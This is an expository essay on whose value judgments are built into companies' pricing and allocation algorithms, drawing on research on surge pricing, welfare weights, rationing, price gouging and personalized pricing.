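# Whose Values Are Built into Companies' Pricing and Allocation Algorithms

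## What it means for a price or an allocation to carry values

A pricing algorithm is a procedure, usually run by software, that determines what a buyer pays. An allocation algorithm determines who gets something scarce, such as a ride on a wet evening, a shift, a flat or an appointment with a specialist. Airlines made software-driven fares common in the 1980s, and hotels, ride-hailing apps and online shops now use their own versions.

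A pricing or allocation algorithm is value-laden when people with different value judgments would have good reason to design it differently. A value judgment is a view about what is good, fair or desirable, and "values" here means such views, not sums of money or the numbers a program stores.

### What the software takes in and puts out

A typical pricing system works in two steps, which *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes while comparing where fairness can enter. The system first estimates how many people, or which people, would buy at each price (the demand), given what the company knows about them and the market. It then picks the price that does best on an objective, the quantity that someone has told it to maximize or minimize. If D(p) is the number of sales at price p, and c is the cost of serving one customer, a system told to maximize profit looks for the p that makes (p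 − c) × D(p) largest.

A small hotel has three empty rooms tonight, and three people each want one. A sales rep would pay up to $180, a cyclist caught in the rain $120 and a student $90. These maximum prices are called their willingness to pay. A room costs the hotel $40 to clean and heat. A guest's surplus is their willingness to pay minus the price, so a rep who pays $120 has a surplus of $60. The hotel's surplus is its profit on the room.

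| Price | Rooms sold | Hotel's profit | Guests' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 for everyone | 1 | $140 | $0 | $140 |
| $120 for everyone | 2 | $160 | $60 | $220 |
| $90 for everyone | 3 | $150 | $120 | $270 |
| Each guest's own maximum | 3 | $270 | $0 | $270 |

If the hotel must charge everyone the same price, a system that maximizes profit charges $120 and leaves one room empty, although the student would have paid more than twice what the room costs to provide. A system that maximizes the total gain, using equally correct arithmetic, charges $90 or less.

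Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time with supply and demand. The hotel might raise the price of its last room at nine in the evening, and everyone who looks at that moment sees the same price. The *dynamic pricing* (2025) update from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator, lists the usual inputs as current bookings, remaining capacity and the time left before the booking date. A price can jump without being dynamic in this sense. Ticketmaster released some standing tickets for the band Oasis at one price and, once those had sold, the rest at a much higher one. The CMA did not count that as dynamic pricing, because the prices did not adjust to demand.

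Personalized pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them, as in the last row of the table. Critics call it surveillance pricing. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, traces the practice to the personal data that companies harvest, such as browsing history and location. Companies can personalize prices without changing the listed price. In research summaries on the tools behind the practice, US Federal Trade Commission staff (FTC, 2025) describe a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because it infers that they will buy anyway. It sends the discount codes to customers it might otherwise lose.

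An allocation rule decides who gets something scarce. When a patient cancels a dentist's appointment, the practice can offer the slot to whoever has waited longest, is in most pain, wins a draw or pays most. The software takes in a list of claimants and some facts about each, applies the rule and returns a name. Pricing and allocation overlap, since a price of $120 also means that the student sleeps elsewhere. The FTC's definition of a targeted pricing tool includes tools that determine quantity and availability for individual consumers.

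### Two accounts of built-in values

Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson (2011), in *Is there an ethics of algorithms?*, proposed a test for whether an algorithm contains a value judgment. It does if and only if, everything else being equal, designers who accept different value judgments would have a rational reason to design it differently or to choose different algorithms for the same problem. By this test, a program that puts words in alphabetical order contains no value judgment, because each list has one correct order regardless of the programmer's morals.

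Kraemer and colleagues' main example of a program that passes the test comes from medical imaging. To diagnose some heart conditions, a doctor needs to know how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat. Blood shows up as a lighter grey than muscle on a magnetic resonance scan, so the software counts every pixel brighter than a threshold, T, as blood. But the image is noisy and the edge of the blood is blurred, and no first principle determines what T should be. The higher T is, the smaller the estimated volume. This makes no difference for a plainly healthy or plainly diseased heart, but in a borderline case the diagnosis can depend on T. An engineer who chooses a reasonable-looking number therefore also shifts the balance between false alarms and missed disease. Kraemer and colleagues argue that a doctor with one patient to protect will usually accept more false alarms, while a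 scientist compiling statistics will want fewer.

By this test, a program that only calculates how to reach a goal somebody else has chosen can itself be value-free, and a seller of pricing tools could use that as a defense. "For the most profit tonight, charge $120" follows from the numbers, whatever the programmer thinks about students and cyclists. That seems right, but whoever chose the goal still made a value judgment. Companies also rarely specify a goal completely. A designer may still have to decide whether to maximize profit tonight or over a year in which an annoyed guest may not come back, and how confident the system must be that someone will pay more before it raises the price. A designer making these decisions is in much the same position as the engineer choosing T.

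Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, examines the finished product in use and defines an embedded value as a built-in tendency to promote or harm some value across the product's central uses. Brey argues against the neutrality thesis, which holds that only the uses of a tool have consequences, not the tool itself. On that view, a hammer is neutral because it can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone. Brey replies that a consequence can be built in without occurring in every use. A petrol car can serve as a barricade or a museum piece, but it burns fuel and pollutes the air in nearly all the uses that keep such cars in production.

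The tendency is more specific when the setting is fixed. Brey adapts an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which a low overpass across the road to an island lets cars through but blocks buses. If most white residents drive and most black residents depend on the bus, the overpass keeps many more black residents than white residents from reaching the island. Pricing software is more like the overpass than the hammer, because it does one job in one market, largely by itself. The CMA notes that fares that climb as departure approaches cost more for people who have to travel at short notice. If people on low incomes tend to book late, which can't be determined from the code, the fare rule works against them too.

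Brey takes a list of ways values enter a system from the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Some values exist before the design, as when loan software reproduces its makers' racial prejudice. Others come from technical limits, as when a small screen cannot show every result, so those the program lists first have an advantage. Others emerge when a system is used in a setting its designers did not foresee, such as a cash machine covered in written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. The machine's designers may not have wanted to exclude anyone. An embedded value therefore need not be the designer's own, which is one reason it is not obvious whose values a system carries.

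### Written rules and side effects

Some assumptions are written down explicitly as rules or weights. The CMA found that some firms cap their prices, or set triggers for human intervention when a price rises too steeply. A $300 cap on a hotel room records a judgment that anyone with access to the settings can read and dispute. A weight can also record a judgment. For example, the hotel could set its system to count each dollar of guests' surplus as some fraction of a dollar of profit. With the numbers in the table, any fraction above one sixth lowers the best single price from $120 to $90.

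A system that maximizes profit alone behaves as if that fraction were zero, even though nobody set it to zero. This implicit assumption is a side effect of the objective. Datasets also produce implicit assumptions. The FTC staff imagine a retailer whose software notices that a shopper chose fast delivery for infant formula and infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who may care less about price. A customer whose profile similarly suggests a new parent might see more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results, without anyone having programmed a rule that tired parents should pay more.

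Defaults are harder to spot. Engineers reuse software components without examining how they work, and Kraemer and colleagues point out that a component's specification does not usually record which outcomes its thresholds favor. A company that buys the software can adopt that judgment without ever knowing it.

Writing a value down helps, but a firm must still decide how to apply it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) distinguishes value specification, turning a vague criterion into something a system can use, from value choice, deciding between criteria that conflict. To "keep prices affordable," a firm must specify what counts as affordable before a computer can apply the criterion. Once keeping prices affordable costs the firm money, it must also choose between affordability and profit.

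*Limits of value transparency in machine learning* identifies three places where values enter: how a company formulates the problem, the risk of harm from wrong conclusions, and specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective in a way its makers did not want. The paper argues that disclosure after the fact suits only problem formulation. It also argues that specification gaming causes serious problems even for attempts to settle the values beforehand, so an explicit objective can still have effects that nobody chose.

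### The case for neutral calculation

Anyone can check that $120 yields the hotel the most profit from a single price, but the calculation doesn't show that the hotel should seek the most profit. The argument that an algorithm is mathematics, and that mathematics has no values, therefore doesn't apply to prices. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) describes a current form of this argument among theoretical computer scientists, who point to results such as the halting problem, a theorem about what machines can compute that holds whatever anyone wants. The paper replies that some theorems are about ethical matters, such as those proving that certain kinds of fairness are incompatible.

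In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of the view that algorithms are neutral. The crudest is that the data are just facts and the rest is just math. Johnson thinks this is obviously false, because data record an unequal society. A more careful version accepts this point about data but holds that engineers can still make value-free design choices. Johnson gives the most attention to a still weaker version, that an ideal engineer, free of worldly pressure, could make such choices in principle.

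One argument against even this is that how accurate a program must be depends on the consequences of a mistake and who suffers them. A program that recognizes human shapes can be right 75% of the time if it switches on office lights, but must be nearly perfect if it steers a car. Another argument is that the supposedly value-free standards engineers use to choose between models, such as simplicity, can harm some people more than others. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping pill Ambien with a simple rule of one recommended dose for men and women. Two decades later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women almost twice what they should have been taking.

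Defenders of neutrality can still propose that algorithms only assign probabilities and leave the decisions to people. Johnson doubts that this avoids the problem, since someone must still accept that the stated confidence is the right one, but is willing to grant the point for argument's sake. Most systems in use do more than assign probabilities, and pricing systems certainly do. A forecast that a traveller would accept $120 with 60% probability may be neutral, but a pricing system outputs a price.

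Not every philosopher accepts the argument for this conclusion. Finite data always fit more than one generalization, and some writers infer that values must guide the choice among them. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Values in machine learning*, denied that this general argument shows learning algorithms to be value-laden. In a later version of the paper, Sterkenburg still calls some of the arguments too quick but agrees that putting a method into practice inevitably involves judgments that go beyond the search for truth. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much the limits of finite data prove by themselves.

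Phillips-Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that a system is neutral, relative to its aim, only if values outside that aim play no role in how it reaches its results. If an agency is legally required to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives but undersupplies provinces governed by a rival party, it lets politics override that aim. Often, though, the aim alone does not determine the result. A system meant to flag foster children at "high risk" of abuse if they return home needs a cut-off, and the aim does not determine whether that is 10% or 50%. A college that ranks applicants by ability must decide how to weigh different kinds of ability against each other. In such cases some outside value has to complement the aim, and the sensible complaint is about which value was chosen.

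Even a random draw depends on a choice about who or what gets an equal chance. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that will interview one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. It can give each candidate an equal chance or each party an equal chance, but not both. A housing lottery involves the same kind of choice. If every applicant gets a ticket, a household with four adult applicants has four chances, instead of the one it would have if each household got a ticket.

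Profit is a clearer aim than ability, so a pricing system may come closer to this sort of neutrality than a search engine or an admissions office can. This is only a limited defence, because Phillips-Brown treats neutrality as a description and fairness as an evaluation, and staying true to an aim is worth only as much as the aim. Neutrality also depends on which aim is used to judge the system. If a company tells customers that its prices balance supply and demand while its engineers tune them for revenue, the system could be true to the intended aim but biased relative to the stated one.

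### Whose values they could be

The company's owners are the obvious candidates for the source of an algorithm's values, since their goal is usually profit. Designers can also build in their values when they choose the data, set the thresholds and interpret vague instructions. Much of the software comes from outside suppliers, whose assumptions may therefore turn up in many shops. The FTC staff drew their early findings from documents supplied by Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey, which act as intermediaries between shops and shoppers.

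Customers influence these systems through their purchases, which feed the demand estimate. Those purchases reflect what people can afford as well as what they want, so the student's $90 may depend more on the student's bank balance than on how much the student wants a bed. Workers are also subject to these systems, through their pay. In January 2025 the FTC asked for comments on whether companies were using surveillance pricing tools to determine the pay of gig workers or employees.

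The public can put its own values into pricing through law. On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to bar businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). The bill allows loyalty programs and discounts for veterans and students. A hotel in the city could still offer the student a student discount, but it could not set the price at $90 because the student's browsing history suggested that was the most the student would pay.

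## Whose gains count when prices rise with demand

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use surge pricing, a form of dynamic pricing, when more people want a car than there are drivers nearby. Fares in the area rise for a few minutes, so some riders give up and some drivers drive to the area. Economists often call the result efficient, usually meaning that it produces a larger total gain in dollars. A dollar counts the same in that total whether it goes to a commuter, a driver or a shareholder.

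### How a surge works

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2020) describes the pricing system Uber ran in Houston in spring 2017. The software divided the city into hexagons about 400 metres across. Every two minutes, it set a price multiplier for each hexagon based on how many people nearby had recently opened the app and how many drivers were available. The exact formula is a trade secret. Before the booking fee, a five-mile, 15-minute trip normally cost $7, or $14 at a multiplier of 2. About 78% of riders saw a multiplier of 1, meaning no surge, and multipliers above 3 were rare.

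Riders see a fare and an estimated pickup time before deciding whether to request a trip. Few riders in Houston seem to have waited for a surge to pass. Drivers see a map of the surge multipliers. Castillo estimates that if a driver would otherwise be equally likely to head in any of four directions, an extra $3 of expected earnings in one of them raises the chance of going that way from 25% to about 30%. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) found in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners* that being able to see the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

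In Houston, 94% of drivers began their shifts outside the central area, and a surge was a poor predictor of fares more than ten minutes later. Castillo therefore assumes that a sudden surge brings no new drivers onto the road, and found no significant sign that it kept drivers working longer. If that is right, most of the extra cars in one hexagon have come from another. By contrast, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that drivers worked more hours after lasting increases in Uber's fares.

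Low fares at busy times can also reduce the number of trips. Ride-hailing apps usually dispatch an idle driver as soon as someone requests a car, and when few drivers are idle, the nearest may be far away. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) models the number of trips per minute as (L − I) / (t + T), where L is the number of drivers working, I is the number of those who are idle, t is the length of a trip in minutes and T is the pickup time in minutes.

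Suppose 61 drivers are working and a trip lasts 15 minutes. With 16 drivers idle and three-minute pickups, the other 45 complete 150 trips an hour. With four idle and six-minute pickups, the total rises to 163. But with one idle and twelve-minute pickups, it falls to 133 because drivers spend so much time traveling to distant riders. Earnings drop, so some drivers go home, and pickups take even longer.

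Castillo and colleagues found this pattern in Uber's Manhattan data from the winter of 2016–17. Once the number of spare drivers fell below a threshold, pickup times and cancellations rose steeply. They calculate that a welfare-maximizing platform limited to one price at all hours would set it higher than 92% of the prices it would charge with surge pricing. A ban on surge pricing could therefore lead to high fares even when demand is low.

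The platform could instead turn away some requests, or match riders only with nearby drivers and let the rest wait. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the work, concludes that surge pricing does better than such changes to matching. But part of the 2017 draft's case against waiting was that Uber's product leaders didn't want to lose the feature that immediately shows riders a car coming towards them. That is a judgment about what riders should get for their money, and other companies have judged differently. DiDi, the largest platform in China, replaced surge pricing with queues.

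### Who gained in Houston

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025), the published version of the Houston study, provides the best evidence on who wins and loses. The 2020 draft describes the data as about half a million trips over three and a half weeks, when Uber was the city's only ride-hailing platform. Castillo used the data to model how riders and drivers behave, then simulated the same market with a uniform multiplier.

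Surge pricing raised the total gain by 2.15% of gross revenue. On $1 million of fares, riders gained $35,700 (3.57%), drivers lost $9,800 (0.98%) and Uber's current profits fell by $5,000 (0.50%). The total probably also includes tax revenue, as it did in the draft, which would explain why it is slightly more than the sum of these parts. These effects are small compared with the value of the service itself. *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* cites an estimate that riders get $1.60 of surplus for every dollar they spend on UberX, Uber's standard service.

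The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Castillo's estimate of the total gain fell from 3.53% in the January 2020 draft to 1.59% in the October draft. But riders gain the most in all three versions, and drivers lose in both the October draft and the published version. Castillo also can't say what would happen where several platforms compete.

Riders complain about surges but gain from them in Castillo's analysis because it compares surge pricing with the uniform price that would suit riders best, rather than with today's fares without the surges. Castillo assumes that Uber would switch to that price if it couldn't surge. In the October draft, it was about 25% above the base fare, high enough to prevent wild goose chases. The average fare is lower with surges, which is why low-income riders gained the most in the draft, with income estimated from the neighbourhood where each rider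 seemed to live. If the average fare were the same, high-income riders would have gained the most, because they value their time and getting a car more highly.

Drivers lose mainly because fares are lower on average. In the draft's comparison at equal average fares, they save about five times as much time per trip as riders do. But the draft values a driver's minute at what the driver earns after costs, slightly above the minimum wage, while riders on their way to an airport or an appointment would pay far more to save a minute. A minute saved for a rider therefore adds much more to the total gain than a minute saved for a driver. This is a standard way to measure gains in dollars, and it favors people with more money.

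Castillo finds that drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes a study of two Chinese cities. The study found that surge pricing could raise drivers' income overall, but part-timers gained the most and full-timers the least.

If a dollar to a driver counted a little over three times as much as a dollar to anyone else, the drivers' loss would cancel out the other gains. Many people would find that weight too high for the average driver and the average rider, but it is less extreme when the driver works full-time near the minimum wage and the rider is a lawyer on the way to the airport.

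Uber's fares seem to give extra weight to riders' gains. In the October draft, the overall price level was the one best for riders, well below the levels that would have maximized short-run profit or the total gain. Castillo attributes this to Uber expecting satisfied riders to be worth more to shareholders in the long run. A pricing objective can therefore favor customers for years even if no one at the company values their gains for their own sake.

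### One car and two riders

Suppose one car is available and two people want it. A lawyer leaving a dinner would pay up to $60, and a cleaner finishing a late shift would pay up to $30. Giving the car to the lawyer produces a gain of $60 rather than $30, so it is the efficient outcome in the economist's usual sense.

But the cleaner may need the ride just as much and have less to spend. A welfare weight is how much one more dollar of gain to a given person counts in the total. If the lawyer's weight is 0.5 and the cleaner's is 3, giving a free ride to the lawyer is worth 60 × 0.5 = 30, and giving it to the cleaner is worth 30 × 3 = 90. A fair lottery between them is worth 60 on average. A queue might do better if the cleaner is the one willing to wait. If the cleaner would have paid $4 to avoid the wait, the queue is worth (30 − 4) × 3 = 78.

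But rides aren't free, and payments change the answer. In *Inequality and Market Design*, Dworczak writes each person's contribution to the total as λ(rx − t), where λ is the welfare weight, r is willingness to pay, x is the chance of getting the good and t is the payment. The money collected also counts, with its own weight, α. The hotel system that maximized only profit in effect gave every guest a λ of zero.

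Suppose the normal fare is $20 and the surge fare is $40. At $40 only the lawyer rides, gaining $20, so the total is 10 + 40α. In a lottery at $20, the lawyer would gain $40 by winning and the cleaner $10, so the average total is 25 + 20α. If the cleaner queues and pays $20, the total is 18 + 20α. The table leaves out the driver's costs because they are the same in each case.

| Who gets the car | Total in dollars | Weighted, ride is free | Weighted, α = 0.5 | Weighted, α = 1 | Weighted, α = 2 |
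|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer (surge fare $40) | $60 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Lottery winner (fare $20) | $45 | 60 | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| The cleaner, after queuing (fare $20) | $26 | 78 | 28 | 38 | 58 |

With the fares included, the surge ranks above the lottery whenever α is above 0.75. The ranking depends less on the two riders than on who gets the extra $20. The surge ranks well above the lottery if the money goes to a driver who earns about as much as the cleaner, but below it if the money goes to a wealthy shareholder. The queue does badly because the wait uses up much of the cleaner's small gain and nobody gains from the lost time.

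The same dispute arose in the comments on Interfluidity's December 2014 blog post *Surge!*. *Surge!* argued that allocating by price maximizes welfare only if people are roughly equal in wealth, since otherwise the rich get the ride even when they care little about it. Nick Rowe replied by asking whether the drivers were richer or poorer than their customers.

A higher fare may also attract a second driver. Suppose one would come for anything above $25, enough to cover time and fuel. At a fare of $28, both people ride. The lawyer gains $32 and the cleaner $2, and the total is 22 + 31α, which is higher than the one-car lottery's total for every α in the table. This is the best argument for surge pricing, since the cleaner gets home too. The argument fails if the second driver won't come for less than $35, because the cleaner still can't afford the ride. And if the driver has come from the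 next neighbourhood, somebody there may now be without a car.

A great deal therefore depends on how many cars a higher fare adds. Interfluidity pointed out that small increases would be enough if drivers responded strongly, yet Uber sometimes tripled or quadrupled its fares. This suggests a weak response, but Interfluidity also acknowledges that Uber profits from a high fare whether or not more drivers appear. The Houston evidence also suggests that drivers respond weakly to sudden surges, though higher earnings do seem to attract more work over months.

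### When rationing beats a market price

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, gave the comparison a simple formula. Imagine a fixed supply of something like basic food or medical help, which society wants to reach the people with the greatest need. Giving everyone an equal share goes wrong because needs differ. Selling it goes wrong because budgets differ. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the advantage of the price system is

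V[ε] − B²p²V[λ].

V[ε] measures how much needs vary among people with the same income. V[λ] measures how much the value of an extra dollar varies from person to person. B is how strongly demand responds to price, and p is the price at which demand equals supply. If the result is negative, equal rations do better.

After a flood, for example, most households on a street may need about the same number of sandbags while their incomes differ widely, so rationing looks good. Tastes for concert tickets vary enormously, so a price is more useful for getting them to the people who want them most. Other things being equal, rationing compares better as the market-clearing price rises, which weakens the case for steep surge pricing. But Weitzman deliberately ignored where the money goes, warning that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

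Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, bring money back into the model. The designer, typically a public authority, can't observe anyone's welfare weight and must infer it from observable labels, such as an income below some threshold, and from what people are willing to pay.

Labels can justify giving away a basic version of the good when people with a certain label have a higher average weight than revenue and would all pay at least something for the good. Those in the group who are least willing to pay then get the basic version free, perhaps by lottery. Willingness to pay alone can justify rationing if low offers strongly suggest hardship, as they might for housing or health care.

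Dworczak gives a rough threshold for when a single price is best. Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly, the average welfare weight is 1 and all the revenue is returned to people in equal amounts. A single price is best if the expected welfare weight is 2 or less at every level of willingness to pay. If it is above 2 at some level, it may be better to offer the good for certain at a high price and a chance of getting it at a lower one. Uber and Lyft's "wait and save" option is similar in form, though the companies may not have had redistribution in mind. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* mentions the option alongside surge pricing.

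Akbarpour and colleagues still expect markets, rather than rationing, to be best in many and perhaps most settings, even for a designer who cares a lot about inequality. Prices do well when the revenue can pay for something valuable, when labels already identify the people in need, or when willingness to pay mostly reflects taste. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) makes the last point with designer handbags, which can go to whoever pays most with little social harm, unlike scarce food, water or housing. A ride is somewhere in between. Someone who pays triple may be rich or may be about to miss a flight, and their willingness to pay doesn't show which.

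### A definition of price gouging

People who dislike surge pricing often call it price gouging, a term many economists have thought too vague to use. In *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, Kominers and Dworczak (2025) say price gouging occurs in a competitive market when a price below the market-clearing level would increase total welfare. They derive their welfare weights from the assumption that an extra dollar matters more to someone with less to spend. They also assume that if the price is too low to clear the market, every willing buyer has the same chance of getting the good.

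Their test is whether

R + E × G < 0.

R is the effect of moving money from buyers to sellers. It equals the number of units sold times the difference between what a dollar is worth to the average seller and to the average buyer, so it is negative if buyers need the money more. G is what buyers gain from trading at the market price. E is the sum of the supply and demand elasticities (how strongly each responds to price) divided by the price, and it determines how much of G a small price cut would destroy.

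In an example with 100 rides at $40 each, a dollar is worth 1 to the average seller and 1.5 to the average buyer, so R is −50. The elasticities are 0.1 for supply and 0.3 for demand, so E is 0.01, and G is 3,000. Adding R to E times G gives −50 + 30 = −20, so the fare counts as gouging under the test. If the supply elasticity were 0.5, E would be 0.02 and the sum would be +10, so the same fare would pass.

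According to Kominers and Dworczak, gouging is more likely under four conditions:

- supply and demand respond little to price
- sellers are richer than buyers
- the price is far above sellers' costs
- many people on low incomes want the good

Hand sanitizer early in the Covid-19 pandemic is their main candidate. Ordinary groceries usually don't qualify, because they have substitutes and their prices stay close to costs.

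Surge fares fit these conditions poorly. Most of the conditions may hold in an emergency, but drivers are often not richer than the people they carry. If the extra money goes to drivers, R may be small or even positive, while the part that goes to Uber's shareholders is easier to count as gouging. The market also isn't perfectly competitive, because Uber sets the fare for all its drivers. Kominers and Dworczak treat high prices due to market power as a separate problem.

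American state laws set similar but cruder limits. Massachusetts prohibits "unconscionably high" prices for necessities during a declared emergency, compared with prices just before the emergency or prices elsewhere, with an exception for increased costs. Minnesota sets the limit at 25% above the seller's recent average and Arkansas at 10%. A multiplier of 1.5 would exceed both limits if the laws covered the ride.

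Even when a price counts as gouging under the test, a price cap may not be the best response. Cutting the price of sanitizer from $50 to $40 saves $10 for people who would have bought it anyway and does nothing for those who can't afford $40. Caps can also encourage hoarding. A family fleeing a disaster might book two hotel rooms at the capped rate and leave none for the next family.

### Leaving fairness to the tax system

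Many economists would reply that fares should allocate cars, and that help for the cleaner should come through taxes and benefits instead. The second welfare theorem supports this view. Under ideal conditions, a society can reach any efficient outcome by transferring money first and then letting markets work.

The example of the lawyer and the cleaner shows why the argument is attractive. If the cleaner gets the car for $20, the cleaner gains $10 and the seller gains $20. If the lawyer pays $40 for it instead, and $15 of that goes to the cleaner, the lawyer gains $20, the seller keeps $25 and the cleaner has $15 in cash. All three are better off than if the cleaner had taken the ride. Anyone who still prefers to give the cleaner the car needs a reason beyond the cleaner's own gain in dollars, such as a belief that everyone should be able to get home.

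But people seldom receive the $15. Weitzman wrote that such compensation is "practically never paid". Dworczak adds that the theorem no longer holds when the authorities don't know who needs help, because offering money to everyone who claims to be poor would give everyone a reason to claim it. People who run housing programs or ride-hailing apps also have little control over the tax code.

These objections don't show that companies should build redistribution into every fare. Taxes can help low-paid workers who never take an Uber and so wouldn't benefit from cheaper fares. But taxes are based on annual income, so they can't help someone stranded at midnight. The argument for leaving redistribution to taxes is most convincing for small, routine surges and least convincing for rare, severe ones. Until that redistribution happens, a company that allocates rides by willingness to pay is still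 deciding who gets home.

### What people consider unfair

Most people don't judge prices by calculating welfare weights. Kominers and Dworczak cite "Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking" (1986), a survey in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found that consumers think sharp price rises in times of need are unfair unless the seller's costs have also risen. A 2023 follow-up by Buccafusco and colleagues, prompted by the pandemic, found a similar pattern, although people tolerated larger increases than most state laws allowed.

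In *Market Clearing Without Consternation?*, Horton tested the idea on Uber by describing surge pricing to online workers and asking how right or wrong it was. Each worker then got one of 18 further statements to accept as true. A large share disliked the policy to begin with. Workers told that Uber had high profits viewed it much more negatively than those told Uber was losing money, which Horton saw as a strong replication of the 1986 result. Views barely improved among workers told that hotels do the same thing, but they did improve among those told that most economists consider surge pricing efficient, which somewhat surprised Horton.

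People's views also depended on how Uber's price-setting was explained. Views improved when people read that an algorithm set the price so that a car would always be available within 20 minutes, and became much worse when they read that Uber set it by guessing how much demand there would be. Horton suspected that the first explanation made the high price look like a by-product and shifted responsibility from Uber's employees to "the algorithm". Horton acknowledged that the two statements also differ in other ways, so the survey can't separate these effects. If Horton is right, a company can benefit from describing its pricing as automatic even though its staff chose the target.

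These norms only partly match the welfare-weight account. Under both, a price rise is harder to justify when it gives the seller a windfall than when it covers higher costs. But the popular rule is mostly about why the price went up, while welfare weights are about who pays and who receives. If bankers leaving a party paid triple fares to drivers on low incomes, the fares would do well on a weighted calculation, but many people might still call them a rip-off. A designer who wanted to respect public opinion would therefore have to choose between people's rule and the concern for the poor that may partly explain it.

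### When companies switch the rule off

Raising prices with demand is hardest to defend in emergencies. Uber faced anger over surge fares during the Sydney café siege in December 2014 and after the London Bridge attack in June 2017, and refunded riders both times. *On Rider Strategic Behavior in Ride-Sharing Platforms* (2024) cites a 2015 ABC News story on how Uber chose its surge cap in emergencies.

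At about 8:24 in the morning on April 12, 2022, a man opened fire on a Brooklyn subway train, and 29 people were injured. Many commuters turned to Uber and Lyft, and prices rose as much as fivefold, including in parts of the city far from the attack. *Towards the Socio-Algorithmic Construction of Fairness* (Dolata and Schwabe, 2023) reconstructs the case from news articles, tweets and Reddit threads. The most widely discussed complaints appeared online between 10:22 and 11:04. Uber first responded publicly at 12:18, from its communications manager's own Twitter account. Both companies eventually turned surge pricing off and offered discounts or refunds.

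The system was working as designed. If it worked as it had in Houston, it mainly measured how many people opened the app and how many drivers were available, and by those measures people fleeing an attack look much like people leaving a stadium. The difference matters to almost everyone, but someone has to give the software that information or step in. Dolata and Schwabe think the companies may have been reacting to public criticism rather than to something they had noticed themselves.

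The companies may have overridden the everyday rule because they accept it only within limits and agree that ability to pay shouldn't decide who escapes an emergency. Or they may have decided that their reputation was worth more than a few hours of surge revenue. The refunds fit both explanations, as does Castillo's finding that Uber gave up short-run profit to please riders in ordinary weeks. A cap that the company had published beforehand, with a clear trigger, would be better evidence of a commitment, because riders could hold the company to it even without an outcry on social media.

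Refunds also come too late to change who rode. Someone who saw a fivefold fare and walked home gets nothing back, while someone who could afford it gets both the ride and the discount. In the example with one car, refunding $20 to the lawyer doesn't help the cleaner. Turning the surge off straight away gives the cleaner a chance at the car, but it removes the drivers' reason to come and risks a "wild goose chase", in which drivers waste time travelling to distant pickups, just when people most need cars.

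A company could avoid part of this dilemma by capping what riders pay while still paying drivers extra. Castillo notes that by 2020 Uber was already adding a separate bonus to drivers' fares instead of multiplying them. With a cap, the company would still have to choose among riders if there were too few cars, and it would have to cover the drivers' bonus from its own money.

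## Charging people according to what they will pay

A surge fare rises for both a lawyer and a cleaner. If the company could tell them apart, it could charge the lawyer $50 and the cleaner $20. Economists call this price discrimination if both riders cost the same to serve. Cinemas have long done it with student tickets, but software lets a seller set a price for each person.

Many people think charging customers according to what they will pay is plainly unfair. In 2000, customers discovered that Amazon was charging different people different prices for the same DVDs. The economist Paul Krugman complained in the *New York Times* that "some people pay more just because of who they are". Defenders of the practice reply that a single price is unequal too, because it takes a much larger share of a student's budget than of a lawyer's.

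### How a seller arrives at a personal price

A seller can't directly observe what customers are willing to pay, and customers may not know themselves. But it can observe which kinds of customers bought at which prices. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra describe using this information to build a personalized pricing system for ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company that charges employers a monthly fee. The customers in the study were small firms, usually with fewer than 50 employees.

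For a month in 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 new firms one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Before seeing a price, each firm answered questions about its location, its type of business, the job it wanted to fill and the benefits it offered. About 24% of the firms that saw the usual price of $99 subscribed, compared with 11% of those that saw $399. Because the prices were random, the researchers could separate the effect of the price from differences between the firms.

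They modelled the chance that a firm subscribes at price p as

exp(a + bp) / (1 + exp(a + bp)).

The number a reflects how much the firm wants the service, and b, which is normally negative, reflects how strongly the price deters it. Both depend on the firm's answers, which the researchers coded as 133 yes-or-no variables. A statistical method called the lasso dropped the variables that did little to predict purchases. An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price to charge a firm is the p that maximizes p times its chance of subscribing.

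Suppose a is 1 for both a restaurant and a staffing agency, while b is −0.01 for the restaurant and −0.005 for the agency. The most profitable price is then about $157 for the restaurant and $313 for the agency, and each has a 36% chance of accepting its price. Each personal price is based on how firms that gave the same answers are likely to respond. Most restaurants with those answers would refuse to pay $157, though about 12% would pay $300.

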